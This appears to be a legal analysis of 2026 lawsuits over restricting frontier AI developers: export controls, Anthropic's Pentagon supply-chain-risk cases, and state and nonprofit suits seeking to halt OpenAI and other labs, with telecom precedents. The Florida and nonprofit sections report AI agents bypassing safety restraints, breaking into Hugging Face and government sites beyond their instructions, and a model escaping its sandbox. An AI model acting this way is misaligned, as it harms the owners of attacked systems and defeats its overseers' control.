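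Legion asked the court to set the letter aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the letter went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind American economic sanctions, which bars the President from restricting the exchange of "informational materials" with foreigners. A chatbot's answers arguably qualify. The weakness in this argument is that Lutnick had not used that statute, and the Harvard essay notes that the Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent limit.

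After *CASA*, even a judge who granted Legion's request could have ordered Commerce to let Anthropic serve Legion and left the requirement in place for all other customers. To undo the whole letter, the judge would have had to set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government could have argued that export law rules this out.

No judge appears to have ruled on an injunction. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access abroad, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. Commerce probably lifted the controls after 30 June, when Mayer Brown still treated the requirement for Fable 5 as current. The reason is unclear, but Anthropic may have fixed the weakness or satisfied officials that it was minor. The suit may have added some pressure, since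 Lutnick granted the first exemptions three days after Legion sued, but negotiations were already under way.

Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the question in the case was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case ended without a court ruling of any kind. The restriction, the most drastic the federal government has yet placed on a frontier model, took effect within hours and lasted at least two weeks for Fable 5.

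### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's case

Anthropic had been much more willing to sue three months earlier, when the Pentagon tried to exclude it from government work. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked for terms allowing every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

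The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might make it supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet national defence needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk.

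These designations exclude a supplier from government work, and the government imposed them because the company insisted on its own safety limits. They are not safety rules, but the lawsuits over them are the best evidence so far of how emergency relief works when the government tells a court that a frontier developer threatens national security.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He complained that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operations, that it had used the press against the Pentagon during private talks, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Joel Thayer of the America First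 Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argued more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that an AI supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It said it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also denied objecting to the operation abroad.

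### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under each went to a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a military procurement law that Congress wrote out of concern about attacks through foreign technology suppliers. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly and could exclude a company from all federal contracts. An analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers.

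Anthropic could challenge the designation under the military procurement law in an ordinary district court, and it chose San Francisco. It had to challenge the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that an excluded company has 60 days to petition that court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

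The San Francisco lawsuit had an effect before the judge ruled, because officials had to explain the order in court and described it much more narrowly than Hegseth had. His announcement had barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers then told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

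Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. According to MacKenzie's *Court Blocks Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she called it "an Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. She delayed the injunction for a week so the government could appeal. The designation under the 2018 act stayed in force because only the D.C. Circuit could review it, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* told contractors.

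On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused the stay that Anthropic had requested on 11 March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", so they agreed to decide the case quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict" than to Anthropic's side, which MeriTalk quotes them describing as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

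Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also had a good answer to the claim of military need, because the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and a stay would have prolonged an arrangement the Pentagon had chosen. But the judges saw the harm as a court overriding the military's choice of supplier during a war, whether or not Claude was dangerous.

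As in *Winter*, the military's needs outweighed the harm to the challenger. A federal agency that restricted a model on national-security grounds could probably expect similar deference.

Within two weeks, Anthropic won one emergency ruling and lost another on nearly the same facts. Agencies and companies could then deal with Anthropic again outside defence work, but contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts.

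### The final rulings

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August after seeing the government's full record, which she found slim. Michael's memo was the only explanation for the government's actions, and he wrote it after two of the three actions she was reviewing. The government had by then backed away from its warning about hidden access to deployed models. It conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its one remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company, partly because of what the company had told the press.

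Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude days before he called the company a threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Agencies including the National Security Agency later began using Mythos, then Anthropic's new model. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it, and misused the procurement law. She ruled against Anthropic on its claim that the President had exceeded his powers and on some claims against individual agencies.

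The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Rao, and Judge Henderson dissented. The table compares how the two courts treated the dispute.

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
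| Actions under review | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the procurement-law designation | Exclusion under the 2018 act |
| Who can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Emergency ruling | Judge granted an injunction in 17 days | Judges refused a stay 28 days after the request |
| Irreparable harm | Threat to cripple the company, and chilled speech | Some harm, but military needs outweighed it |
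| National-security claim | Deserved deference, but officials' own conduct contradicted it | Deserved more deference than other agency judgments |
| Free-speech claim | Government retaliated | Government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Allowed because of urgency |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

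Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilful control, which requires no bad motive. On that reading, the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, so the majority thought it irrelevant that the company cannot reach into a model it has already delivered. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that remain "trapped in amber".

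The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower procurement law. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and would not have cared about its views on AI regulation. Both could be partly right, because the two courts were reviewing different actions. Refusing a term the customer considers essential is an ordinary reason to lose that customer, but it does not explain why a Pentagon contractor should have to stop using Claude in its unrelated commercial work, as Hegseth first announced. Even so, Michael's complaints about the press appear in the memo that supported both designations, and the majority's account makes them seem oddly irrelevant.

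Henderson, one of the three judges who refused the stay in April, argued in her dissent that the act's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. She warned that whichever developer replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, made a similar complaint about the effect on ordinary commercial contracts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

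Henderson's reading seems better. Every AI developer decides how its models behave, so under the majority's reading any developer that keeps a usage limit could qualify as a supply chain risk. The majority's strongest point is that a military customer cannot check every use of Claude by every contractor and may reasonably prefer what it called "a clean break". But the Pentagon could have made that break by not buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

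### What the refusal of a stay cost Anthropic

The Pentagon, citing urgency, had given Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. On 19 March, while the D.C. Circuit was considering the request for a stay, the Pentagon sent Anthropic a further notice with its supporting documents. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on 3 June. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government told the court it should still decide the case, while Anthropic complained that it should have heard about the rejection sooner.

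In September the majority held that any error over notice had become harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge". Lin had concluded that the errors in her case were not harmless. The D.C. Circuit's approach gives an agency a reason to act first and fix its procedure later, because it can hold the hearing it skipped during the months of litigation while its order stays in force. A stay in April would have removed that advantage by requiring the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic before excluding it again.

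In early March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the beginning of September. Although the D.C. Circuit expedited the case, it ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition. Even if Anthropic had won, the ruling would have come about three weeks after the deadline for removing Claude. The refusal of a stay therefore decided whether Anthropic could keep its Pentagon business during those months, regardless of the final ruling.

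For a future federal safety rule, the choice of statute may therefore matter as much as the evidence of danger. If Congress sent challenges to a licensing law straight to the D.C. Circuit, as it did in the 2018 act, developers could not seek out a sympathetic district judge, and a panel would hear the first request for emergency relief. Developers would still have the retaliation claim that succeeded in San Francisco. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance and betrayal. Frontier developers lobby constantly about AI policy, so almost any of them could claim that a restriction was punishment for its views. The claim would be much weaker if the regulator had published its technical reasons before imposing the restriction and had not insulted the developer.

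### The appeals

Neither Pentagon case is over. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, either before the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling conflicts with Lin's and gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

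Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected on 20 November that the D.C. Circuit probably would rehear this one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, though the dissent and the disagreement with the San Francisco court help Anthropic. The rehearing request was still pending in late November, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 act remained in force.

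## Lawsuits that ask judges to restrict AI developers

Anthropic sued to escape restrictions, but other plaintiffs sued in 2026 to have restrictions imposed on frontier developers. They argue that these developers already break ordinary consumer and nuisance law, so a judge can stop them without waiting for a legislature. An interim ruling for the plaintiffs in any of these cases would act as a safety rule, probably a stricter one than any state has enacted.

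### Florida's request

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The complaint relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop conduct that unreasonably endangers the public's health, safety or property.

The case was in federal court for part of the summer. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, holding that a consumer claim under state law does not become a federal case just because it cites a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). That ruling helped Uthmeier, because a government can get an early order more easily in Florida's courts than in federal court.

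On 28 September he asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. His main request would bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes his other requests, which would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent, and forbid it to misrepresent the product's safety and accuracy. They would also restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

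Most of these requests follow from the June complaint, but the request to halt development goes further. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state first sought orders on marketing, children's data and compliance with consumer law. A judge who finds that a company has lied about its product would normally order it to stop lying, and would need a further reason to stop it from building the next one. That reason has to come from the nuisance claim. Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

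An ordinary plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction in Florida must show a substantial likelihood of winning, that they would suffer irreparable harm, that money damages would be inadequate, and that the injunction would benefit the public. Florida appeals courts have relaxed this test for governments. When officials seek an injunction to enforce the state's police power, judges presume irreparable harm and disregard whether other remedies are available. The state's nuisance statute also lets a judge issue a temporary injunction without a bond, which usually compensates a defendant if the order turns out to be wrong.

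So Uthmeier, unlike a federal agency under *Starbucks*, may not have to prove that a disaster is likely to happen during the lawsuit. He still has to show that OpenAI is probably breaking Florida law.

### The evidence and OpenAI's answer

Much of Florida's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion describes several cases in which, by OpenAI's own account, its models bypassed safety restraints while completing tasks, including a break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. The motion also describes attempts to hack US government websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site.

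The state also relies on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. The incidents vary in severity, and most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The report is also weaker evidence than a company's own statements, which courts generally admit against it, because a news report of what other people found is hearsay.

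Florida's most original argument is that OpenAI has already agreed with it, since the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The state quotes Paul Christiano, who said when he joined OpenAI's board in September that rapid progress might soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. It also cites an OpenAI essay and a letter signed by 1,300 people who work in the industry, both of which say that someone should enforce a slowdown if one proves necessary.

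These statements make it awkward for OpenAI to call the danger imaginary, but they are much weaker evidence that OpenAI is breaking the law. A company can think its whole industry needs new limits without admitting that it has broken existing rules or wanting limits that apply only to itself. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, took roughly this position, telling Axios that the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

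Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. If Altman did, neither side would oppose it, much as in Colorado, where xAI and the state agreed to halt enforcement of a law. OpenAI has shown no sign of accepting. As of early December, ten weeks after Uthmeier filed, the court does not appear to have held a hearing or ruled, and OpenAI has remained free to develop models.

### Whether the motion made OpenAI pause

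OpenAI announced that it was pausing some training on Friday 25 September, before Uthmeier filed the following Monday. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

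OpenAI had also halted development in July, after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

On the day of the motion, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour. The company attributed the delay to its own researchers' concerns, and was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. The June lawsuit may have added to the general pressure, but there is no evidence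 that the September motion caused either decision.

The pause complicates Florida's case because OpenAI can argue that no emergency exists now that it has stopped the most worrying work. Florida can answer that OpenAI stopped voluntarily and could restart whenever it chooses. In practice, an injunction would change who decides when training resumes. OpenAI now judges its own safeguards, while Florida wants to require third-party approval.

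### A suit against five developers

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the latest name of Elon Musk's AI company, from developing or deploying any new AI models. The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* also include Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the request as a freeze, which goes further than Florida's request because Florida would let OpenAI continue with approved guardrails.

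The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that violate almost any other law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. That wording closely follows California's statutory definition of a nuisance, so the underlying violation is probably nuisance here too. To establish standing, the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies threaten. California's courts accept this theory more readily than federal courts do.

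Cyberattacks are the strongest part of the nonprofits' case, because AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and the owners are identifiable victims. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also alleges that the companies' systems are proliferating bioweapons, and the complaint warns of a permanent loss of human control. Those dangers are much larger but harder to prove in court. A judge might well decide that the proven incidents justify an order about agents and computer security, which would fall far short of a freeze on advanced AI development.

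ABC News mentions no request for a preliminary injunction, only the freeze that the complaint seeks at the end of the case. Without a preliminary injunction, the companies can keep releasing new models until the case reaches judgment. Plaintiffs can ask for faster relief, as a woman suing as Jane Doe did in April when she applied to the same court for a temporary restraining order against OpenAI (Edelson PC, *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*, 2026).

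The nonprofits may have good reasons to wait. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before trial, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. But the nonprofits, unlike a state, get no presumption that the public's harm outweighs the defendant's. California law also requires a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post security for the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. Halting new models at five leading AI companies could cost them billions of dollars, and no charity could guarantee more than a tiny part of that. Judges have some discretion over the amount, but it would be extraordinary to halt new models before trial on a token bond.

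A preliminary injunction would also give the groups most of what they want before a trial, which can be a reason to deny it. In March 2025, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, objecting that he sought "the ultimate relief of the case on an expedited basis", according to Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025).

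### Eight more states, and subscribers who object to a slowdown

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, each in their own state's courts, under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Such laws commonly let the state ask for an injunction as well as penalties. Counting Florida's case, nine state judges could therefore end up considering restrictions on OpenAI.

OpenAI would have difficulty getting these cases combined before one judge. Federal courts can combine related cases only if they have jurisdiction over them, and the Florida ruling suggests that suits like these will stay in state court. If the judges issued different orders about how ChatGPT must behave, OpenAI could try to run a different version in each state or apply the strictest order everywhere, which is often simpler for software. In that case, one state judge could set a rule for the whole country,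 even though federal judges can no longer issue universal injunctions in most cases.

Another group of plaintiffs objects to slowing AI development. On 18 September, ten days before Florida's motion, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

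Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, allows rivals to reach the same conclusion separately, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that courts must dismiss a complaint that alleges only parallel conduct. OpenAI may lawfully adopt a pause on its own, and companies are generally free to jointly ask the government for regulation.

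The subscribers have some evidence beyond speeches. A week before they sued, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Discussing an agreement is not the same as making one, but safety would be a poor defence if the companies did make one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already chosen competition.

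A developer that wants its rivals to slow down too is therefore safer under a court order than under a private pact, because a company that obeys a contested order has not agreed to anything. A joint settlement with the nonprofits would be riskier than a contested order, because if the five companies negotiated a common pause to end the case, subscribers could claim that the settlement itself was the illegal agreement.

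### Whether judges can write the rule

A judge who granted Florida's main request would act as a regulator. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, since anyone who disobeys can be held in contempt. The judge would have to say which models count as new, which guardrails suffice, who may approve them and what happens if the approver and OpenAI disagree. California, New York and Illinois spent many months on easier questions, and none tried to require approval.

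Florida's partial reply is that an independent expert would do the technical work. Courts do appoint monitors and special masters, for instance to oversee prisons and polluted sites. But a monitor usually checks compliance with an existing standard, and there is no accepted standard for when a frontier model is safe enough to train. A legislature could set one. Some federal proposals would also deliberately give judges a role by requiring the government to go to court before it could block a model.

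A Florida appeals court rejected a similar request in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001). Miami-Dade County had sued gun makers and asked for an order requiring safer designs. The court held that the county was trying to regulate firearms through judges because it could not do so by legislation, and that courts may not enact regulations "in the guise of injunctive relief". OpenAI will surely cite this case. Uthmeier can respond that he is enforcing statutes that authorize him to sue. He can also point out that a gun maker loses control of a gun once it is sold, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change it at any time. The second distinction is good, but it better supports an order about how ChatGPT operates than one about which models OpenAI may train.

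California judges can also decline to hear an Unfair Competition Law claim that would require them to do an agency's job. In 2007 an appeals court refused to decide whether a group of nursing homes had enough nurses, because that was a task for the state's health department. The nonprofits can answer that no agency licenses frontier models, so judges have no agency to defer to. The companies would say the legislature chose not to require licenses, since SB 53 imposes publishing and reporting duties but does not restrict development.

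Judges have sometimes stopped a new technology without designing rules for it. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the first approved outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria, a University of California experiment meant to protect crops from frost. The Foundation on Economic Trends, an advocacy group, had shown that the National Institutes of Health approved the experiment without a proper environmental review. The appeals court upheld the part of the order that blocked the experiment, which did not take place until 1987. Because federal law required the agency to study the risks first, the judge did not need to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. No comparable law requires anyone to review an AI model before its developer trains it, so plaintiffs have to argue about the danger itself.

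### A Florida order and California's laboratories

OpenAI trains its models outside Florida and has customers around the world. A Florida court order against developing new models would deprive people in Texas and France of products that their own governments allow. The Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that Alabama could not punish a carmaker to change conduct that was lawful in other states, and OpenAI could ask for the same protection.

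Uthmeier's best answer is that an unsafe agent can attack a Florida hospital from any server in the world, so the danger begins when the model exists. The *Pork Producers* ruling helps him a little, since the Court tolerated a state law with large effects elsewhere. But that law governed what people sold in California. The equivalent here would be a ban on offering new models to Floridians, which a judge could order with much less legal risk. Such a ban might still have a considerable effect, because few companies want to withhold their latest product from a state of more than 20 million people.

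The nonprofits chose a better place to sue, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, and a California judge would mostly be regulating companies based in the state. But developers elsewhere, including those in China, could continue, so a judge weighing the public interest would have to consider how much a freeze on five companies would improve safety.

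### Harm that has not happened yet

Florida writes that no OpenAI agent has "compromised a water supply or shut down a power grid -- yet". Its argument for a halt rests mostly on the risk of future harm. The state can rely on a presumption of irreparable harm only after it shows that OpenAI is probably creating a nuisance, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to stop a nuisance before it occurs unless the harm is highly probable.

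The plaintiffs' best precedent may be *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). An Illinois village sued to close a chemical waste site that state regulators had licensed. Experts testified that the chemicals would probably escape and might explode, although no disaster had occurred. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to close the site and remove the waste, reasoning that a court need not wait for an injury that is highly probable. The experts could explain how those chemicals would move through the soil at that site. Nobody can yet explain in comparable detail how a future model would cause mass deaths, though the recent break-ins make it quite easy to defend a forecast of further cyberattacks.

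In 2008 two men asked a federal judge in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the Ninth Circuit later called the feared harm speculative. The physicists who built the collider had studied the risk and found none. In the AI cases, by contrast, some of the most prominent warnings come from the people building the technology, so a judge could not dismiss the fear as one held only by outsiders. But what Christiano calls "a meaningful risk" is well short of highly probable.

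A plaintiff who wins an early order may not keep it for long. On 20 April 1974 a federal judge in Minnesota ordered Reserve Mining, an iron ore company, to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior immediately, which would have closed its plant. The Eighth Circuit suspended the order two days later. In 1975 the appeals court agreed that the waste was a potential threat to health but gave the company reasonable time to stop, and the dumping continued until 1980. A judge who ordered OpenAI to halt development could expect an appeal within hours, and the appeals court would have to decide whether to keep the order in place long before a trial tested the evidence.

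## How early court orders affected telecommunications and online platform rules

Several rules for telephone companies, internet providers and online platforms have been through an emergency order, an appeal and a final judgment. They give some idea of how long an early order can delay a rule and how often judges' first impressions turn out to be right. No safety rule for frontier AI developers has yet been through all three stages.

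| Rule | Early ruling | Later result | Time out of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal price rules for sharing local telephone networks | Appeals court suspended them, September 1996 | Supreme Court revived them, January 1999 | 28 months |
| California's net neutrality law | State agreed not to enforce it, October 2018 | Judge refused an injunction, February 2021; Ninth Circuit affirmed, January 2022 | Almost 26 months |
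| New York's cheap broadband law | Judge blocked it, June 2021 | Appeals court upheld it, April 2024 | 43 months |
| Federal net neutrality rules | Appeals court suspended them, August 2024 | Same court set them aside, January 2025 | Never took effect |
| Mississippi's social media law for minors | Judge blocked it, July 2024 | Appeals court let it take effect, July 2025, before any final ruling | Most of a year |
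| EU duty to publish an advertising archive, for Amazon | Judge suspended it, September 2023 | Higher court restored it, March 2024 | 6 months |

### Local telephone competition

Until the 1990s most Americans could buy local telephone service from only one company. In February 1996 Congress required these local monopolies to share their networks with competitors and gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write the rules.

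Under the FCC's rules, state regulators set the price a newcomer paid to use an established phone company's network. They had to base it on what the network would cost with the most efficient technology available, regardless of what the company had actually spent. States that didn't want to do the calculation could use the FCC's default prices. A separate "pick and choose" rule let a newcomer take the cheapest terms for each item from any of the company's existing agreements with others.

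In August 1996, two telephone companies asked the FCC to suspend the rules. The Justice Department and 16 private parties opposed the request, and the FCC (1996) refused it on 16 September. Eleven days later, the Eighth Circuit issued a temporary stay. On 15 October, in *Iowa Utilities Board v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), the court replaced it with a narrower stay that suspended only the pricing and pick-and-choose rules until the case ended. The FCC let the remaining rules go ahead.

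The judges thought the companies had "a better than even chance" of showing that Congress had left local prices to the states. They also found that negotiations were already breaking down because newcomers were holding out for the FCC's default prices. The companies could not recover their losses from anyone if the rules were later overturned. The judges then considered which mistake would be easier to correct, which is roughly Posner's reasoning without the numbers. If they suspended valid rules, the parties could later amend their contracts to match, but if they left invalid rules in force, they thought the parties would find it very hard to return to free bargaining.

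The Supreme Court declined to lift the stay that November, and the Eighth Circuit struck down the pricing rules in July 1997. But in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the FCC did have authority over local prices. It also upheld the pick-and-choose rule, which the stay had suspended along with the pricing rules. The Court set aside the FCC's list of network parts that companies had to share, because the agency had not properly considered whether newcomers needed them all. Neither the stay nor the Eighth Circuit's ruling had blocked that list.

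The 1999 ruling settled who could set a pricing method but not whether the method was lawful. William Barr, who argued for the telephone companies, said in Verizon's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Blanket Unbundling Rules* that the companies would fight the method and expected to win. The Eighth Circuit agreed with them in July 2000 but let the method stay in use during the appeal. In *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. FCC* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Eighth Circuit again. The Eighth Circuit dismissed the last challenges in August 2002, six years after the FCC issued the rules.

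It is hard to say how much competition the stay prevented, because state regulators went on setting prices without the federal rules. The stay probably hurt newcomers in Florida, where the FCC's default price was much lower than the state's. In Iowa the FCC's price was much higher, so suspending it did newcomers little harm. If a judge suspended the Illinois audit requirement, no other regulator would already be doing the same job.

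### California's net neutrality law

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or charging websites for priority. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015, repealed them in 2018 and adopted them again in 2024. Its power to impose them depends on how it classifies broadband. If broadband is a "telecommunications service", the FCC can regulate providers much as it regulates telephone companies. If it is an "information service", the FCC has very little power over them.

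After the 2018 repeal of federal net neutrality rules, California passed its own, SB 822. The governor signed it on 30 September 2018, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2019, according to Inside Global Tech's *Net Neutrality Update* (2018). The Justice Department sued immediately, and trade associations followed. On 26 October the state agreed not to enforce the law until a D.C. Circuit case about the federal repeal was over.

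In October 2019 the D.C. Circuit held in that case that the FCC could not stop states from passing net neutrality laws after giving up its own authority over the subject. California's law nonetheless stayed on hold for almost 17 more months. The time for further appeals had to run out, the companies renewed their request for an injunction in August 2020, and the judge then took more than six months to rule. The agreement, which had looked like a wait for one decision, suspended the law for over two years. The state could have avoided much of this delay by agreeing to pause the law only until the D.C. Circuit ruled or until a fixed date.

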